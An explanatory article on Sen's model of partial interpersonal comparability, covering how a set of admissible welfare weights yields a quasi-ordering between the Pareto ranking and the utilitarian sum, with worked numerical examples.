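# Partial Interpersonal Comparability: Social Rankings from Ranges of Welfare Weights

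## Comparing welfare between people, and rankings with gaps

Partial interpersonal comparability is an approach to ranking social outcomes when some people do better in one outcome and others do better in another. It belongs to welfare economics and to social choice theory, the study of how to derive a collective ranking from individuals' preferences or welfare. For example, a new road may shorten commuters' journeys but bring noise to the people who live beside it. Judging whether the road is an improvement overall requires some view of how the commuters' gain compares with the residents' loss.

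The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) that economists had given almost all their attention to two extreme positions. Alfred Marshall had assumed that welfare is fully comparable between people, and Lionel Robbins that it is not comparable at all. Sen developed a continuum of assumptions between the two. An evaluator accepts several weightings of individual welfare as reasonable and ranks one outcome above another only if it ranks higher under all of them, which leaves gaps in the ranking where the weightings give conflicting results.

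### Utility functions and their scales

An option, or social state, is a possible outcome for a whole group, and what matters about it here is how well off each person would be in it. A utility function (many authors write "welfare function") assigns a number to each option for one person, with higher numbers for options in which that person is better off. Suppose that Ann and Ben face three options:

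| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 2 |
| z | 1 | 0 |

How much these numbers mean depends on the kind of scale. If utility is ordinal, only their order matters. Ann is best off in x and worst off in z. The squares of the numbers, 16, 4 and 1, would give the same information, as would any other transformation that preserves the order.

Cardinal utility also carries information about the size of differences. Ann's step from y to x is worth 2 and her step from z to y is worth 1, so the first is twice the second. Squaring her numbers changes this ratio, because the steps become 12 and 3. The only changes that always preserve such ratios are multiplying all of Ann's numbers by the same positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying by 10 and adding 5 gives 45, 25 and 15, and the upper step is still twice the lower.

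Both kinds of scale measure one person's welfare at a time, so we can't yet compare Ann's 2 and Ben's 2 in option y.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

There are two main ways to compare welfare between people. A comparison of levels is a judgement such as "Ann in z is worse off than Ben in y". A comparison of gains, or unit comparison, is a judgement such as "Ann gains twice as much from a move from y to x as Ben loses". Either kind of comparison may be possible without the other.

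Sen made these ideas exact by specifying which changes of scale leave the information unaltered, and requiring that the social ranking stay the same under any such change. A comparison is meaningful if it holds after every one of these changes. The definitions in the table follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In them, uᵢ is the utility of person i, and every multiplier a is positive.

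| Assumption | Harmless changes of scale | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | Any increasing transformation, a different one for each person | Each person's own order |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with separate aᵢ and bᵢ for each person | Also the ratios of each person's own gains |
| Level comparability | Any increasing transformation, the same one for everybody | The order of levels across people |
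| Unit comparability | auᵢ + bᵢ, with a common a and separate bᵢ | The ratios of gains across people |
| Full comparability | auᵢ + b, with a common a and a common b | Both levels and gains across people |

Two familiar rules rank x and y differently. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility and puts x (total 5) above y (total 4). Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person and puts y (minimum 2) above x (minimum 1).

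Under cardinal non-comparability, we may triple Ben's numbers alone. The totals then become 7 for x and 8 for y, which reverses their order. The sum therefore cannot rank the options, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Under unit comparability, we may not triple Ben's numbers alone, but we may still add 10 to them. The totals become 15 and 14, so x keeps its lead of one. But Ann is now the worst-off person in both options, with 4 in x and 2 in y, so maximin's order changes. Level comparability has the opposite effect. It allows a common transformation that raises every 2 to 3 and leaves 0, 1 and 4 unchanged. This preserves maximin's order but changes the totals to 5 for x and 6 for y.

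Full comparability supports both rules but still provides fairly little information. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives an example with two people. Suppose a rule ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 turns this into a tie between (10, 10) and (9, 12), while doubling them and subtracting 10 turns it into a tie between (10, 10) and (6, 18). The rule must include all three ties, so it cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot distinguish a society in which everyone is destitute from one in which everyone is rich, because adding a constant to all utilities does not change the ranking.

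### Robbins's objection

The British utilitarian economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries freely compared gains between people. A standard argument for redistribution began from the premise that the more income a person has, the less that person values an additional pound. From this, they inferred that a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and concluded that a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production does not fall.

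Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, argued that the inference fails because its premise concerns one person's choices, while the next step compares two people's experiences. If observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A does at given prices. Neither test would help them decide whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Robbins imagined a member of a high caste who claims to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a member of a lower caste, a claim that an opponent could call hateful but could not refute.

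People compare one another's welfare every day, and Robbins was willing to assume, for purposes of public finance, that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction. Robbins concluded only that this assumption is "essentially normative" and has no scientific standing. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), Robbins described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender.

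The economist W. S. Jevons had made a similar point in 1871, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) reprint in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same in all directions. This corresponds to the freedom to choose a separate multiplier aᵢ for each person, since multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 1,000 changes none of his choices.

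The argument is sound about choices, but other evidence may still bear on the multiplier. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that people could hardly understand the minds of others without comparing them with their own. Sen adds that comparisons of advantage can concern incomes, general-purpose resources or what people are able to do and be, rather than mental states. There is ordinary evidence about these.

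Reviews of Robbins's *Essay* in the 1930s were mostly hostile, as Scarantino shows in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, but the profession still moved in Robbins's direction. From 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to build a "new welfare economics" without interpersonal comparisons of utility.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension of it

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little remains possible without such comparisons. Arrow considered rules that take in everybody's preference ordering and return a social ranking, and laid down five conditions, here in their usual modern form:

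- Universal domain: the rule works for every logically possible combination of individual orderings.
- Ordering: the social ranking is complete (it ranks every pair) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z).
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
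- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others prefer.

With three or more options, no rule for a finite group of at least two people meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for instance, fails the second. If a third of the voters rank x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the rest z above x above y, majorities favour x over y, y over z, and z over x.

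Arrow's framework uses only orderings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Sen proved in 1970 that replacing the orderings with cardinal utility functions does not remove the impossibility as long as there is no comparison between people. Roberts explains why. Strength of preference within one person is a relation between differences, such as Ann's step from y to x against her step from z to y, and it takes at least three options to state. Independence requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utilities for those two options. If Ann's utilities for x and y are 4 and 2, they can be rescaled to 100 and 1 (multiply by 49.5 and subtract 98), or to any other two numbers in the same order. Only their order can therefore affect the social ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

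Comparing welfare between people does remove the impossibility. Maximin satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, under level comparability, and the utilitarian sum satisfies them under unit comparability. Roberts also reports a sharper result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers. If gains are comparable but levels are not, the rules that satisfy the conditions are weighted sums, which multiply each person's utility by a fixed weight before adding. Also requiring the rule to treat everyone alike leaves only the unweighted sum.

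Most social choice theorists no longer think, as they once did, that interpersonal comparison is the only way to avoid the impossibility. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that some rules avoid it by giving up independence instead. Relative utilitarianism, for example, rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then adds them. In the case of Ann and Ben, it gives x a total of 1.5 and y about 1.33. If Ben's utility in z rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, his rescaled score for x falls from 0.5 to 0. The total for x then falls to 1, which ranks it below y, although nobody's welfare in x or y has changed. Baccelli argues that such rules still rely on interpersonal comparisons of a kind, since they compare an option's place within Ann's range with its place within Ben's.

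### The exact sum and the Pareto ranking

The two positions that Sen found in the literature lead to very different rankings. The exact sum ranks every pair of options, because one total is always larger than the other or equal to it. But it requires a precise rate of exchange between each person's gains and everyone else's.

The Pareto ranking needs no exchange rates. It ranks one option at least as high as another only when nobody is worse off in it. In the example, it ranks x and y above z because Ann and Ben are both better off in either one than in z. It does not rank x against y, because Ann does better in x and Ben does better in y. One person's loss is enough to leave two options unranked, however much the others gain, and few public policies affect millions of people without harming any of them.

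Sen's Nobel lecture illustrates the difficulty with the burning of Rome. If Nero enjoyed the fire, the Pareto ranking cannot place an unburnt Rome above a burnt one, because Nero is worse off without the fire. Most people would readily accept that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, even without knowing exactly how his utility compares with each citizen's. Partial comparability is meant for judgements of this kind.

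### Unranked and equally good

The Pareto ranking is a quasi-ordering, or preorder, which is a relation that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive but need not be complete. It is transitive because if nobody is worse off in x than in y, and nobody is worse off in y than in z, then nobody is worse off in x than in z. The Pareto ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness.

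In a complete ordering, either one of two options is better or they are equally good, meaning that each is at least as good as the other. A quasi-ordering also allows two options to be unranked, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

An unranked pair is not a tie, and a small improvement to one option shows the difference. Let Ben's utility in y be 3 instead of 2, so that x gives Ann 4 and Ben 1, while y gives Ann 2 and Ben 3. The exact sum is now 5 for both options, so they are tied. Let x⁺ be a slightly better version of x, with 4.1 for Ann and 1.1 for Ben. Its total is 5.2, so it ranks above both x and y. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie in this way, because if x⁺ is better than x, and x is exactly as good as y, then by transitivity x⁺ must be better than y.

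The Pareto ranking also places x⁺ above x, since both people gain. But it leaves x⁺ and y unranked, like x and y, because Ben is still worse off in x⁺ (1.1) than in y (3). If x and y had been equally good, x⁺ would have been better than y.

Declaring all such pairs equal would make the ranking complete but intransitive. The Pareto extension rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does this by counting two options as equally good whenever neither is better for everyone. It would rank x⁺ equal to y and y equal to x, but x⁺ better than x.

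## How a set of admissible weights produces a ranking

Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. An invented example shows that we can answer this without comparing their welfare precisely. Suppose that 100,000 other Romans each lost 1 unit of welfare and that Nero gained 10 units, measured on his own scale. The fire raised total welfare only if one of Nero's units was worth more than 10,000 of anyone else's. Jevons imagined a mind a thousand times more susceptible than another. Even if Nero had such a mind, his gain would count for only 10,000 against a loss of 100,000.

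We may be confident in the answer partly because of the legend that Nero started the fire, which would be a crime whatever the sum of welfare. But the answer is the same if the fire was an accident and Nero only enjoyed watching it. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) mentions present-day decisions that also need only rough comparisons, such as confining a few people to stop a plague from reaching millions.

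### From welfare functions to a weight set

Sen set out the model in the 1970 article and in the book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). The book alternates informal chapters with starred ones that contain the proofs. Chapter 7 discusses interpersonal aggregation in words, and chapter 7*, *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970), treats it formally. Sen published a one-page correction in *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (1972).

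Each person i has a cardinal welfare function uᵢ. Its unit and zero point are arbitrary, so the evaluator picks one version for each person and keeps to it. A weighting w then gives each person a positive number wᵢ, the welfare weight, which converts that person's units into a common currency. To compare two options p and q under this weighting, the evaluator adds up everyone's weighted gains and losses:

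D(w) = w₁[u₁(p) − u₁(q)] + w₂[u₂(p) − u₂(q)] + … + wₙ[uₙ(p) − uₙ(q)]

If D(w) is positive, p is better than q under that weighting, and if it is negative, p is worse.

With a single weighting, this is a weighted form of utilitarianism. Sen admitted a whole set of weightings, the "coefficient set" or weight set, and required them to agree. Under this intersection rule, p is at least as good as q if and only if D(w) is zero or more for every weighting in the set. There are then four possible results:

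- p is better than q if D(w) is never negative and is positive for at least one weighting.
- q is better than p if D(w) is never positive and is negative for at least one weighting.
- p and q are equally good if D(w) is zero for every weighting.
- p and q are unranked if D(w) is positive for some weightings and negative for others.

The rule compares only gains, since any constant added to a person's utilities cancels in the subtraction. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles D(w) without changing its sign. The weights also depend on the scale used for each person's utilities, so an evaluator who multiplies Ben's utilities by ten must divide Ben's weights by ten to express the same judgement. A limit such as "no weight may be more than twice another" therefore makes sense only if the evaluator has first chosen scales on which equal weights are a reasonable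 starting point.

All the weightings have to agree for the same reason that a meaningful comparison had to survive every harmless change of scale. Tripling Ann's weight has the same effect on D(w) as tripling Ann's utilities, so the weight set amounts to a list of the changes of scale that the evaluator is willing to treat as harmless. The list includes every combination of multipliers under cardinal non-comparability, but only multipliers common to everyone under unit comparability. Partial unit comparability covers the cases in between, and a weight set describes each of them exactly. In his Nobel lecture, Sen calls this "precisely articulating the exact extent of inexactness".

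Consider three people, A, B and C, and four options:

| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| y | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 5 | −2 |

Option s is the status quo, and the other rows show how much each person would gain or lose by leaving it. The zeros in the first row do not mean that the three people are equally well off. Suppose the comparability bound k is 2, so any two weights can differ by a factor of at most 2.

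In a move from s to x, A gains 6 and B loses 2. The admissible weighting least favourable to x gives B twice A's weight. The total is then 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, which is still positive, so x ranks above s. In a move from s to y, A gains 3 and B loses 2. The same weighting now gives 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, but giving A twice B's weight makes the total 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The rule therefore leaves y and s unranked.

### Properties of the ranking

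The intersection rule always produces a quasi-ordering. It is reflexive because every difference is zero when we compare an option with itself. To see that it is transitive, suppose that p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r. For each person,

uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(r) = [uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)] + [uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(r)]

If we multiply both sides by wᵢ and add over all persons, the total for p against r is the sum of two nonnegative totals, so it is also nonnegative. This holds for every admissible weighting, so p is at least as good as r.

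The ranking also contains the Pareto ranking. If nobody is worse off in p than in q, none of the differences is negative. All the weights are positive, so D(w) is never negative. If at least one person is also better off in p, D(w) is positive under every weighting, and p is strictly better.

Removing weightings from the set can only add ranked pairs. Anything true of every weighting in a set is also true of every weighting in a subset, so existing rankings remain. An unranked pair may become ranked if the weightings that prevented a ranking are removed. For example, if the evaluator lowers k from 2 to 1.25, the least favourable total for y against s rises from −1 to 3 − 1.25 × 2 = 0.5, so y now ranks above s.

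Narrowing the set of weights never reverses a judgement. At most, "better" can weaken to "equally good", if all the remaining weightings give the two options the same total. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about how far to narrow the set without contradicting each other's rankings. If one evaluator's set contains the other's, the more cautious evaluator, who has the larger set, ranks fewer pairs.

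Ties become very rare once the evaluator allows any latitude in the weights, that is, once k is greater than 1. Two options p and q are then equally good only if they are equally good for each person. A tie requires D(w) to be zero under every admissible weighting. If we start from equal weights and raise Ann's weight slightly, D(w) changes by the size of the increase times Ann's difference between p and q, so it stays at zero only if Ann is equally well off in both. The same argument applies to everyone else.

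### The two poles

The exact sum and the Pareto ranking are the two extreme cases of the rule. If the set contains only one weighting, the rule ranks every pair, because there is no other weighting that could order a pair differently. If the weights are also equal, the result is the plain utilitarian sum.

At the other extreme, the set contains every possible list of positive weights, and the resulting ranking is exactly the Pareto ranking. We already know that it contains the Pareto ranking, so we only need to show that it adds nothing. Suppose that at least one person, say Ben, is worse off in p than in q. We can give Ben a weight so large that his weighted loss exceeds everyone else's weighted gains combined. D(w) is then negative, so p is not at least as good as q. For example, in a move from s to x where A gains 6 and B loses 2, weights of 1 for A and 4 for B give 6 − 4 × 2 = −2.

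Any other weight set produces a ranking between these extremes. The ranking includes every Pareto judgement and never contradicts the weighted sum under any weighting in the set. Raising k from 1 moves the ranking from that of the plain sum towards the Pareto ranking. With only a few options, it can reach the Pareto ranking at a low k. For the four options above, the two coincide once k exceeds 3.

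### The weight set as a convex cone

Because only the ratios between weights matter, we can picture a weighting as a direction. With two people, we can plot Ann's weight on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The weightings (1, 2), (2, 4) and (10, 20) lie on one ray from the origin and give the same ranking of the options. If neither weight may be more than twice the other, the admissible weightings fill the wedge between the rays through (2, 1) and (1, 2).

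This wedge is a convex cone. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of its members, and it is convex if it also contains every weighted average of them. Pivato describes the vector of weights in Sen's model as an unknown member of a convex cone. *Coalition preferences with independent prospects* uses the same geometry for incomplete preferences in general, representing a preference by a cone of utility vectors, which is a single ray if the preference is complete.

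We can also draw the changes that count as improvements, with Ann's gain on the horizontal axis, Ben's gain on the vertical axis, and losses as negative numbers. Under the Pareto ranking, the improvements fill the quarter of the plane where neither person loses, an angle of 90°. Under the plain sum, they fill half the plane, or 180°. With k = 2, they fill a wedge of about 143°. On one edge, Ann loses 1 for every 2 that Ben gains, and on the other, Ben loses 1 for every 2 that Ann gains.

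With two people, the angle of the weight cone and the angle of the improvements always add up to 180°, so more doubt about the weights means a smaller angle of improvements. The weight cone's angle is zero for the plain sum, about 37° for k = 2, and 90° for the Pareto ranking. These angles do not measure the share of real decisions that the rule would settle, which depends on the options people face.

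Requiring the weight set to be convex makes no difference to the ranking. Suppose that D(w) and D(v) are both zero or more for two weightings w and v. A blend of the two, with a share t of w and a share 1 − t of v, has the total

t × D(w) + (1 − t) × D(v)

which is also zero or more. A committee of two members who each insist on one exact weighting thus ranks the same pairs as an evaluator who accepts both weightings and everything between them.

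We therefore need to check only the extreme weightings, those at the edges of the cone that are not blends of any others. If all of them support a judgement, so does every other weighting in the cone. The Pareto ranking is the special case in which all positive weightings are admissible. The edges of that cone are the axes, each of which gives all the weight to one person. The axes are not admissible themselves, because everyone else gets zero weight, but there are admissible weightings as close to them as we like. Checking the edges in this case means checking that no individual is worse off.

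With three people, the rates at which we compare their utilities must be consistent. If one unit for A is worth two for B, and one unit for B is worth two for C, then one unit for A must be worth four for C. Any weighting meets this requirement, since it gives each person a single number. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, derived a condition of this kind from preferences. They allowed groups to have incomplete preferences over risky prospects, but assumed that some pairs of people had complete ones. They also assumed that if two groups with no members in common both prefer p to q, the combined group does too. This imposes a "no arbitrage" condition on the rates of comparison, much as exchange rates among three currencies must be consistent.

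Limiting the ratio of weights for some pairs also limits it for others. If the evaluator limits the ratio to 2 between A and B, and between B and C, the ratio between A and C can be as high as 4. In the four-option example, the limit of 2 applies to all three pairs, so it rules out the weighting (4, 2, 1).

### Ranking the four options

With three people and k = 2, the cone has six extreme weightings, in which every weight is 1 or 2 and the weights are not all the same. The table gives the total for the first option against the second under each weighting, with the weights in the order A, B, C.

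| Comparison | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (1,2,1) | (1,2,2) | (1,1,2) | (2,1,2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against s | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | x is better |
| z against s | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | z is better |
| x against y | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | x is better |
| y against s | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Unranked |
| x against z | 7 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 3 | 9 | Unranked |
| z against y | −1 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 0 | −3 | Unranked |

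For example, A is 6 units better off in x than in z, B is 7 worse off, and C is 2 better off. The weighted total of these differences is 12 − 7 + 2 = 7 under the weights (2, 1, 1), but 6 − 14 + 2 = −6 under (1, 2, 1).

The intersection rule therefore ranks three of the six pairs. The Pareto ranking ranks only one, placing x above y, because A gains and the other two people are unaffected. In every other pair, each option is worse than the other for somebody. The plain sum ranks all six pairs because the four totals differ (4 for x, 3 for z, 1 for y and 0 for s).

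Two of the three pairs that the intersection rule ranks involve the status quo, s. An evaluator with these weights can conclude that x and z would each improve on s, although B would lose from x and C from z, but cannot conclude which of the two is better. The unweighted sum is one unit higher for x than for z, and that lead disappears if B's weight is even slightly higher than the others'.

For n people and any k above 1, there are 2ⁿ − 2 extreme weightings, which is more than a million for 20 people. But testing whether p is at least as good as q under a single bound k requires only the weighting least favourable to p. This gives a weight of 1 to everyone who gains in moving from q to p and a weight of k to everyone who loses. So p is at least as good as q exactly when the total gains are at least k times the total losses. In moving from y to z, B gains 7 while A and C together lose 5.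 With k = 2, z does not rank above y because 7 is less than twice 5.

Unanimity is a demanding standard because a single admissible weighting can block a ranking. In the comparison of y with s, y has the higher total unless B's weight is at least one and a half times A's, yet a few weightings near the edge of the cone are enough to block the judgement. The evaluator may regard those weightings as far-fetched, but under this rule can only keep them or exclude them. Sen notes in the Nobel lecture that the study of inexactness can be extended to "fuzzy" characterizations, which would allow a weighting to be admissible to a degree.

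### The objection from inequality

Every weighting in the set produces a weighted sum of gains and losses, which does not depend on how well off people were to begin with. In the example, z ranks above s because B gains 5 and C loses 2. The ranking would be the same if B already had high welfare and C had very little. Giving C a higher weight would not solve the problem, because C would keep that weight even as the best-off person.

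The lecture gives a well-known case against the utilitarian sum. If a disability leaves someone with less welfare from any given income, a utilitarian who divides a fixed total would give that person a smaller share. Partial comparability does not prevent this. Suppose each extra pound gives Ann 2 units of welfare and Dev, who has a disability, only 1. If weights may differ by a factor of up to 1.5, moving a pound from Dev to Ann yields at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 under every admissible weighting. The intersection rule therefore ranks the transfer as an improvement, and it would rank the next one the same way if the figures stayed the same.

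One possible defence of the model is that it makes the most of limited information. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if we can compare people's gains but not their levels, weighted sums are the only complete rules available. This explains the model's form, but it does not help an evaluator who can compare levels at least roughly and thinks they matter.

Sen accepts the complaint about the sum, but replies in the lecture that comparing welfare between people does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, since the same comparisons can support rules that are sensitive to inequalities in well-being and opportunity. The intersection rule does not commit anyone to utilitarianism either, because rankings can be required to agree whether or not they come from a sum. If each ranking is reflexive and transitive, the judgements common to all of them form a quasi-ordering, whatever method produced each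 ranking.

For instance, the evaluator can add the square roots of people's utilities, so that a unit counts for more when a person has less. Suppose that levels are comparable, and that B has 20 units in s and 25 in z, while C has 2 in s and none in z. As before, B gains 5 units in moving from s to z and C loses 2, but B's square root rises by about 0.53 while C's falls by about 1.41. Even if B has twice C's weight, B's weighted gain of about 1.06 is smaller than C's loss. With the same bound on the weights, s now ranks above z under every admissible weighting, reversing the earlier result.

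Maximin can also work with rough comparisons. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of (4, 1) in one option and (2, 2) in another, and Ben's scale may be up to half a unit too high or too low relative to Ann's. The worst-off person does better in the second option for every error in this range, so the second option ranks higher. If the error could be as large as 2 units, Ben's utilities might be 3 and 4. The minimum would then be higher in the first option (3 rather than 2), so the pair would be unranked.

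These alternatives require more information than the original model because they use levels as well as gains. Under them, evaluators can also disagree about how much priority the worse-off should have. An evaluator who is unsure can admit several degrees of priority and again keep only the judgements that hold under all of them. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) characterise a criterion of this type, using a set of concave functions instead of a set of weights. Cato and Fleurbaey build quasi-orderings that account for fairness and lie between the Pareto ranking and a complete social ordering.

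## How much comparability is enough

The intersection rule can still rank options under a wide range of welfare weights if the options differ enough. When the ratio between any two people's weights is at most k, we can calculate for each pair of options the largest k at which the rule still ranks them.

### The gains-to-losses test

Let G be the summed gains of everyone who does better in x than in y, and let L be the summed losses of everyone who does worse. Only the weighting least favourable to x matters, and it counts losses k times as heavily as gains. So if anyone loses, x is at least as good as y exactly when

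G/L ≥ k

If nobody loses, x is at least as good as y at any k.

Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, describe the two-person case informally. A planner can reasonably favour a state that is much better for one person and only slightly worse for the other, but may be unable to decide when the gain and the loss are similar in size. They also use the philosopher John Broome's device of holding one option fixed and improving the other little by little. There is often a "zone of indeterminacy" between the versions that are clearly worse than the fixed option and those that are clearly better.

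The bound k sets the edges of this zone. If Ben loses 2 units from a change and k = 2, the change is an improvement when Ann gains at least 4 and a deterioration when she gains 1 or less. For gains in between, the two options are unranked. With k = 1.25, the zone runs only from 1.6 to 2.5. With k = 1, it shrinks to the single point 2, where the two options are equally good.

### When the ranking becomes complete

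The earlier example had four options: the status quo s, x (A gains 6 and B loses 2), y (A gains 3 and B loses 2) and z (B gains 5 and C loses 2). The table shows the result of the test for each of the six pairs.

| Judgement | G | L | Holds up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is better than y | 3 | 0 | any k |
| x is better than s | 6 | 2 | k = 3 |
| z is better than s | 5 | 2 | k = 2.5 |
| y is better than s | 3 | 2 | k = 1.5 |
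| z is better than y | 7 | 5 | k = 1.4 |
| x is better than z | 8 | 7 | k = 8/7 |

As k falls, the ranking gains judgements one at a time, starting from the top of the table. At k = 8/7 (about 1.14), the ranking is complete and agrees with the plain sum, even though the evaluator still allows one person's unit of welfare to be worth up to a seventh more than another's.

The same is true of any finite list of options whose totals all differ. Each pair has its own critical value above 1, and limiting the latitude to the smallest of these values gives a complete ranking. But that value may be very close to 1. If C lost only 1 unit in z instead of 2, x and z would have the same total. Moving from one to the other would then involve gains of 7 and losses of 7, so any latitude would leave the pair unranked.

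How much comparability we need therefore depends on what we want to know. An evaluator who trusts the weights only to within a factor of 2.5 can say that x and z both improve on the status quo, but needs weights accurate to about 14 per cent to choose between them. If z were unavailable, x would be the best option for every k up to 3.

When options vary continuously, no k above 1 produces a complete ranking. Suppose a town can set a levy at any level t. The levy lowers Ben's welfare by t² units and funds a service that raises Ann's by 4t units. When the town raises the levy from t to t′, the ratio of Ann's gain to Ben's loss is 4/(t + t′). The unweighted sum of their welfare is highest at t = 2. With k = 1.25, every level below 1.6 is worse than 1.6, and every level above 2.5 is worse than 2.5, but no two levels from 1.6 to 2.5 are ranked. For any k, the unranked range is 2/k to 2k. The rule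 excludes most of the levels the town might consider, but it leaves only one if and only if the comparison is exact (k = 1).

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) says that quite often "rather limited levels of partial comparability" will be adequate for social decisions. This is plausible for choices such as famine relief, where the gains far exceed the losses. It is less plausible for fine adjustments to a tax or budget, where the last small change tends to bring nearly equal gains and losses. How often the claim holds depends on the mix of decisions a society faces, which we cannot work out from the algebra.

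How much comparability is enough also depends on what we count as one option. Suppose A gains 3 units and B loses 2 from one project, B gains 3 and A loses 2 from another, and the effects add up. Each project alone passes the test only up to k = 1.5. Together, they leave both people 1 unit better off, so the package passes at any k. An evaluator who examines the projects one by one may therefore hesitate over each, even though carrying out both would harm nobody.

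### Putting a number on comparability

Roberts describes Sen's model with a number b, the smallest admissible ratio between two people's multipliers, which is 1/k in the notation used here. It equals 1 when people's gains are exactly comparable and approaches 0 as comparability disappears, so it can serve as a degree of comparability. Raising b narrows the weight set, so it never makes the ranking less complete. In the four-option example, the ranking is complete when b is at least 7/8.

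One number is enough here because the same bound applies to every pair of people. If the bounds differ, we can score each pair by dividing the smallest admissible ratio of their weights by the largest, then average the scores. But the average can mislead. Suppose Mira is certain that A's and B's units are worth the same, but thinks C's unit may be worth anything from a tenth of theirs to ten times as much. Her scores are 1, 1/100 and 1/100, which average 0.34. Tom allows a factor of 2 in either direction for every pair, so his scores are all 1/4. His average is lower than Mira's, even though he can compare C with the others much more precisely.

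Mira has the higher average, but her ranking is not an extension of Tom's. Tom ranks z above s because B's gain of 5 is more than twice C's loss of 2. Mira cannot rank that pair, because C's loss might count for as much as 20 against B's gain of 5. She does rank y above s, because A's gain of 3 exceeds B's loss of 2 at equal weights, while Tom leaves that pair unranked. Each ranks three of the six pairs, but only two of those pairs are the same.

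The average reliably indicates completeness only among nested weight sets, where each set contains the next. A single bound for everyone guarantees nesting, as does any procedure that tightens some bounds and loosens none.

Roberts also suggests a way to rank more pairs without narrowing the set. The evaluator assigns probabilities to the admissible utility functions and ranks one option above another when nearly all the probability favours it. With k = 2, for example, option y has a higher total than s unless B's weight is at least 1.5 times A's. If the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is uniformly distributed within the bounds, the probability that y is better is about 79 per cent. The evaluator must then decide whether 79 per cent is enough and defend the choice of probabilities, which a weight set alone does not require.

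### Rough measurement of one person's welfare

The test assumes that we know exactly how large each person's gains are on that person's own scale. For A, the step from s to y and the step from y to x are each worth 3 units. We can measure such steps by offering A gambles. If A is indifferent between y for certain and an even chance of s or x, then y lies halfway between s and x.

But A may not have such exact preferences. Suppose A would choose y over a one-third chance of x (with s otherwise), and would choose a two-thirds chance of x over y, but cannot decide when the chance is in between. If we keep s at 0 and x at 6 on A's scale, y may be anywhere from 2 to 4. A's welfare is then only partially cardinal. We know more than the order of the three options, but not the exact ratio of the welfare differences between them.

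Blackorby's *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (1975) was among the earliest papers to extend Sen's model in this direction. Kaushik Basu (1980) developed "quasicardinal" utility functions. These require only that people have reasonably consistent preferences over even-chance gambles, according to Pivato's *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (2011). In 2007, Piggins and Salles remarked that the large literature on interpersonal comparisons had hardly developed Sen's model, and named Blackorby and Basu as exceptions.

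Imprecision about A's welfare in y weakens two of the six judgements in the table. A's gain in moving from s to y may now be as small as 2, which only matches B's loss, so y ranks above s only at k = 1. In moving from y to z, A may lose as much as 4, so the losses total 6 while B gains 7, and z ranks above y only up to k = 7/6, instead of 1.4. The pairs that do not involve y are unchanged, and x still ranks above y because A certainly prefers it.

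If y could lie anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, y and s would remain unranked even at k = 1, because A might gain less than B loses. Exact comparison between people cannot make up for measurement this rough within one person, so people who argue only about k can overlook what prevents the ranking.

Ben Fine also took up Sen's model in 1975. Fine (1996), in *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference*, treats the two kinds of imprecision together. Restricting the range of utilities we may assign to people makes the sum more decisive. We can interpret the restriction either as a higher degree of comparability between people or as a change in what Fine calls the "degree of ordinality", which concerns the intensity of one person's preferences. The better we know A's preferences, the rougher our comparison of A with B can be. In the example, y ranks above s if A's smallest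 possible gain is at least 2k, so y must be at least 3 on A's scale when k = 1.5, but only 2.5 when k = 1.25.

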